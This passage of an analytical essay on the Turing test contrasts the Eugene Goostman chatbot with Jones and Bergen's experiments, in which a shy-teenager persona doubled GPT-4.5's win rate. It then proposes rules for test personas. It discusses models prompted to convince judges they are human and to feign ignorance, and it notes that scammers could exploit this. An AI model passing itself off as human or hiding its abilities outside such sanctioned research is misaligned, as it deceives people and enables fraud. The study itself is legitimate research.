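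The criticism is right that the character narrowed the test, but it goes too far if it means that the judges could do nothing, because they could still have asked questions suited to a child. But the character also made persistent questioning seem impolite. Few adults would press a foreign child who had just dodged a question, and the organisers had asked the judges to be courteous.

### "Not required to imitate professors"

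Veselov's main defence was that the test "is about imitation of humans, it's not about artificial intelligence". He defended Goostman's age and English by telling The Calvert Journal that "adults also don't know everything" and that English was a second language for him and many of his colleagues. He told RFE/RL that anyone can say they don't know the answer and that programs "are not required to imitate professors".

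He was right about the rules, which allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. But Turing proposed the imitation game as a criterion for thinking. If the game has nothing to do with intelligence, winning it cannot be the milestone in artificial intelligence that the University of Reading announced. Veselov seems to have accepted this. He was not sure that Goostman was an achievement in computer science and described it to RFE/RL as more of an entertainment technology. In The Moscow Times' *Russian Bot First Ever to Pass Turing Test* (2014), one of Goostman's makers said the bot had not yet proved its sentience.

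A stronger defence is that a 13-year-old is human too. Children understand what people say to them, make plans and tell lies, and a machine that judges could not tell from a real child would be remarkable. Near the end of his 1950 paper, Turing suggested that it might be easier to build a machine with a child's mind and then educate it than to build one with an adult's mind.

Goostman also lacked the ability to learn, which was Turing's reason for choosing a child. Its makers chose one because children don't know much. A judge could test for learning by explaining a simple rule, such as the scoring in an invented card game, and asking the partner to apply it. A boy of 13 with basic English could probably do so. Goostman could not even remember that Kurzweil had told it where he lived. The defence would work for a program that talked like a child, but Goostman resembled a child mainly in having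 excuses for its mistakes.

### GPT-4.5 with and without a character

With large language models, an experimenter can measure what a persona contributes by changing the few paragraphs of instructions that describe the character. Jones and Bergen did this in their five-minute three-party games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang and did not know much about the wider world.

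In other games, Jones and Bergen gave the same models no character, but still told them that they were taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. The models were also given recent news and a description of the screen the players would see. The table shows how often each model won.

| Model | Judges | Without a persona | With the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Students | 28% | 69% |
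| GPT-4.5 | Online workers | 42% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 | All | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Students | 26% | 45% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Online workers | 47% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | All | 38% | 56% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, a gain of 37 percentage points (95% interval about 28 to 47). LLaMa-3.1 gained 18 points (about 7 to 29). Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges. With the groups combined, its 36% is probably a little better than ELIZA's 23%, but neither score would count as a pass.

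The experiment does not show which part of the persona made the difference. The slang may have mattered more than the ignorance, or the shyness may have shortened the replies. An experimenter could find out by removing one trait at a time.

Jones and Bergen argued that needing a persona doesn't undermine the result, because every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and a model with no prompt would fail simply by identifying itself as an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. These are good replies to the complaint that prompting is cheating, but they don't address the separate complaint that this particular character makes the judge's job harder.

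Temtsin and colleagues made that complaint about Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party experiment. Jones and Bergen had prompted GPT-4 and GPT-4o to be "young and kind of sassy", "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and "pretty bad at math". Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games and GPT-4o in 77%. Temtsin and colleagues saw a similarity to Goostman and suggested that the prompt may have influenced judges in the same way. They did not extend the comparison to GPT-4.5, but a 19-year-old who doesn't know much is clearly a similar character.

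GPT-4-Turbo was also given a persona, but a student at the judges' university would have few excuses for not knowing the campus. It lost all but one of its games, though the model's age and stiff instructions may have mattered more than the persona.

Jones and Bergen answer the charge that a machine can pass by using tricks by pointing to the three-party format. In each game the judge compares the machine with a real person, so seeming plausible is not enough. They wrote in their preprint that the machine must appear more human than each real person it meets. In the journal version they wrote, more accurately, that it must appear more human than half of those people. They concluded that a model might fail for superficial reasons but could not succeed by tricks alone.

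The odds formula supports much of this. At best, an excuse makes a bad answer equally likely from a person and a machine, so the judge learns nothing from it. If the other partner then gives any sign of being human, the judge should choose that partner. An excuse alone therefore cannot get a machine above 50% against people who are trying to seem human. GPT-4.5 reached 73%, so its messages must have given judges positive reasons to think it was human, or the real people must have given judges reasons to think those people were not.

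The second possibility is why "tricks alone" overstates the case. The reason judges gave most often for their verdicts, in 27% of cases, was linguistic style, such as a typing mistake or "more 'humanly' language". If judges expect machines to write carefully, a machine prompted to use slang can beat a person who writes carefully. This is still a trick, even though it works when judges compare the two side by side.

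Goostman played three-party games too and lost most of them, whereas GPT-4.5 won almost three-quarters of its games. The format therefore can't explain the difference between their results either.

Goostman's persona excused the program's real failures, such as its inability to say how many legs a camel has. GPT-4.5 can answer that question and thousands of harder ones, so its persona has to hide knowledge, much as Turing expected a machine to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. A judge who accepts "I don't know" from either program cannot find out whether it lacks the answer or is hiding it.

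### Manner or intelligence

A few paragraphs describing a shy teenage persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without improving its reasoning or other underlying abilities. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA. GPT-4o can write programs and translate between languages, and ELIZA can do neither, so a test that ranked them as equals would be useless for measuring intelligence.

Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures humanlikeness as the judge imagines it, not intelligence directly. In the summary of their two-party study with two colleagues, they likewise report that style and social and emotional qualities mattered more than traditional notions of intelligence. Because people's ideas of machines change, the same transcript might pass one year and fail a few years later.

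But manner and intelligence are not completely separate, because playing a character consistently while answering whatever a stranger types takes an ability that Goostman lacked. LLaMa-3.1 received the same persona as GPT-4.5 and gained only half as much, so the instructions cannot account for the whole result. ELIZA could not have followed them at all. Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it is "relatively easy" to prompt the models to be indistinguishable from people, but a person still had to write the prompt because the models did not identify on their own what would make them seem human.

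A pass is direct evidence that a machine can stand in for a person with certain kinds of judges for a certain length of time. This matters in practice because a scammer needs nothing more. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Whether a pass is also evidence of intelligence depends on the questions the judges asked. It would be strong evidence if they asked the machine to explain a line of poetry and then challenged each explanation, as in Turing's sample examination, but even a high score would be weak evidence if they asked about its hobbies.

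### A rule for characters

Organisers can't simply ban personas. Warwick and Shah pointed out that a machine has no childhood or home town, so it must invent some sort of life or reveal that it is a machine. Matching the machine with hidden humans of the same kind isn't enough either, because the silent typewriter would pass that test.

A workable rule would be to allow a character only if real people with its traits can show that they are human. The organisers could recruit some of these people to play against ELIZA, with judges who know what kind of person to expect. The character would be allowed if the judges picked the real people in at least three-quarters of the games. Ukrainian 13-year-olds writing in English would probably pass, and so would shy 19-year-olds. People who never reply would fail, as would patients too suspicious to answer a question.

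The makers of a program could design their own character, test the program against hidden humans who match that character, and claim only that it passes as that sort of person. The University of Reading could then have announced, if the results had supported it, that a program passes as a Ukrainian boy with limited English.

Makers who want to claim that a machine passes as human in general should let the organisers assign its character. The organisers might write short descriptions of five adults, such as a nurse of 45 or a retired bus driver, based on the people who will serve as hidden humans, and give the machine one at random before each game. This would prevent makers from spending 13 years refining a single character or choosing the most successful of several prompts. A language model can take on a new character immediately, but a program like Goostman could not, because its lines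 were written for one character.

If the machine played 96 games as each of five characters, the organisers could measure each win rate to within about ten percentage points. The total of 480 games is fewer than half the number Jones and Bergen ran in their five-minute experiment. The average win rate should decide whether the machine passes. Even if its true rate were 50% in every role, the lowest of its five scores would typically be about 44%, so one slightly weak result should not count as a failure. But if a machine won 75% of its games as a teenager and 30% as a nurse, the organisers should report that it passed only as a teenager.

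They should also run some games in which the hidden humans play the machine's character, working from the same description. If people pretending to be shy 19-year-olds win as often as GPT-4.5 did, much of the model's advantage came from the character. If they win less often, the model plays the part better than they do.
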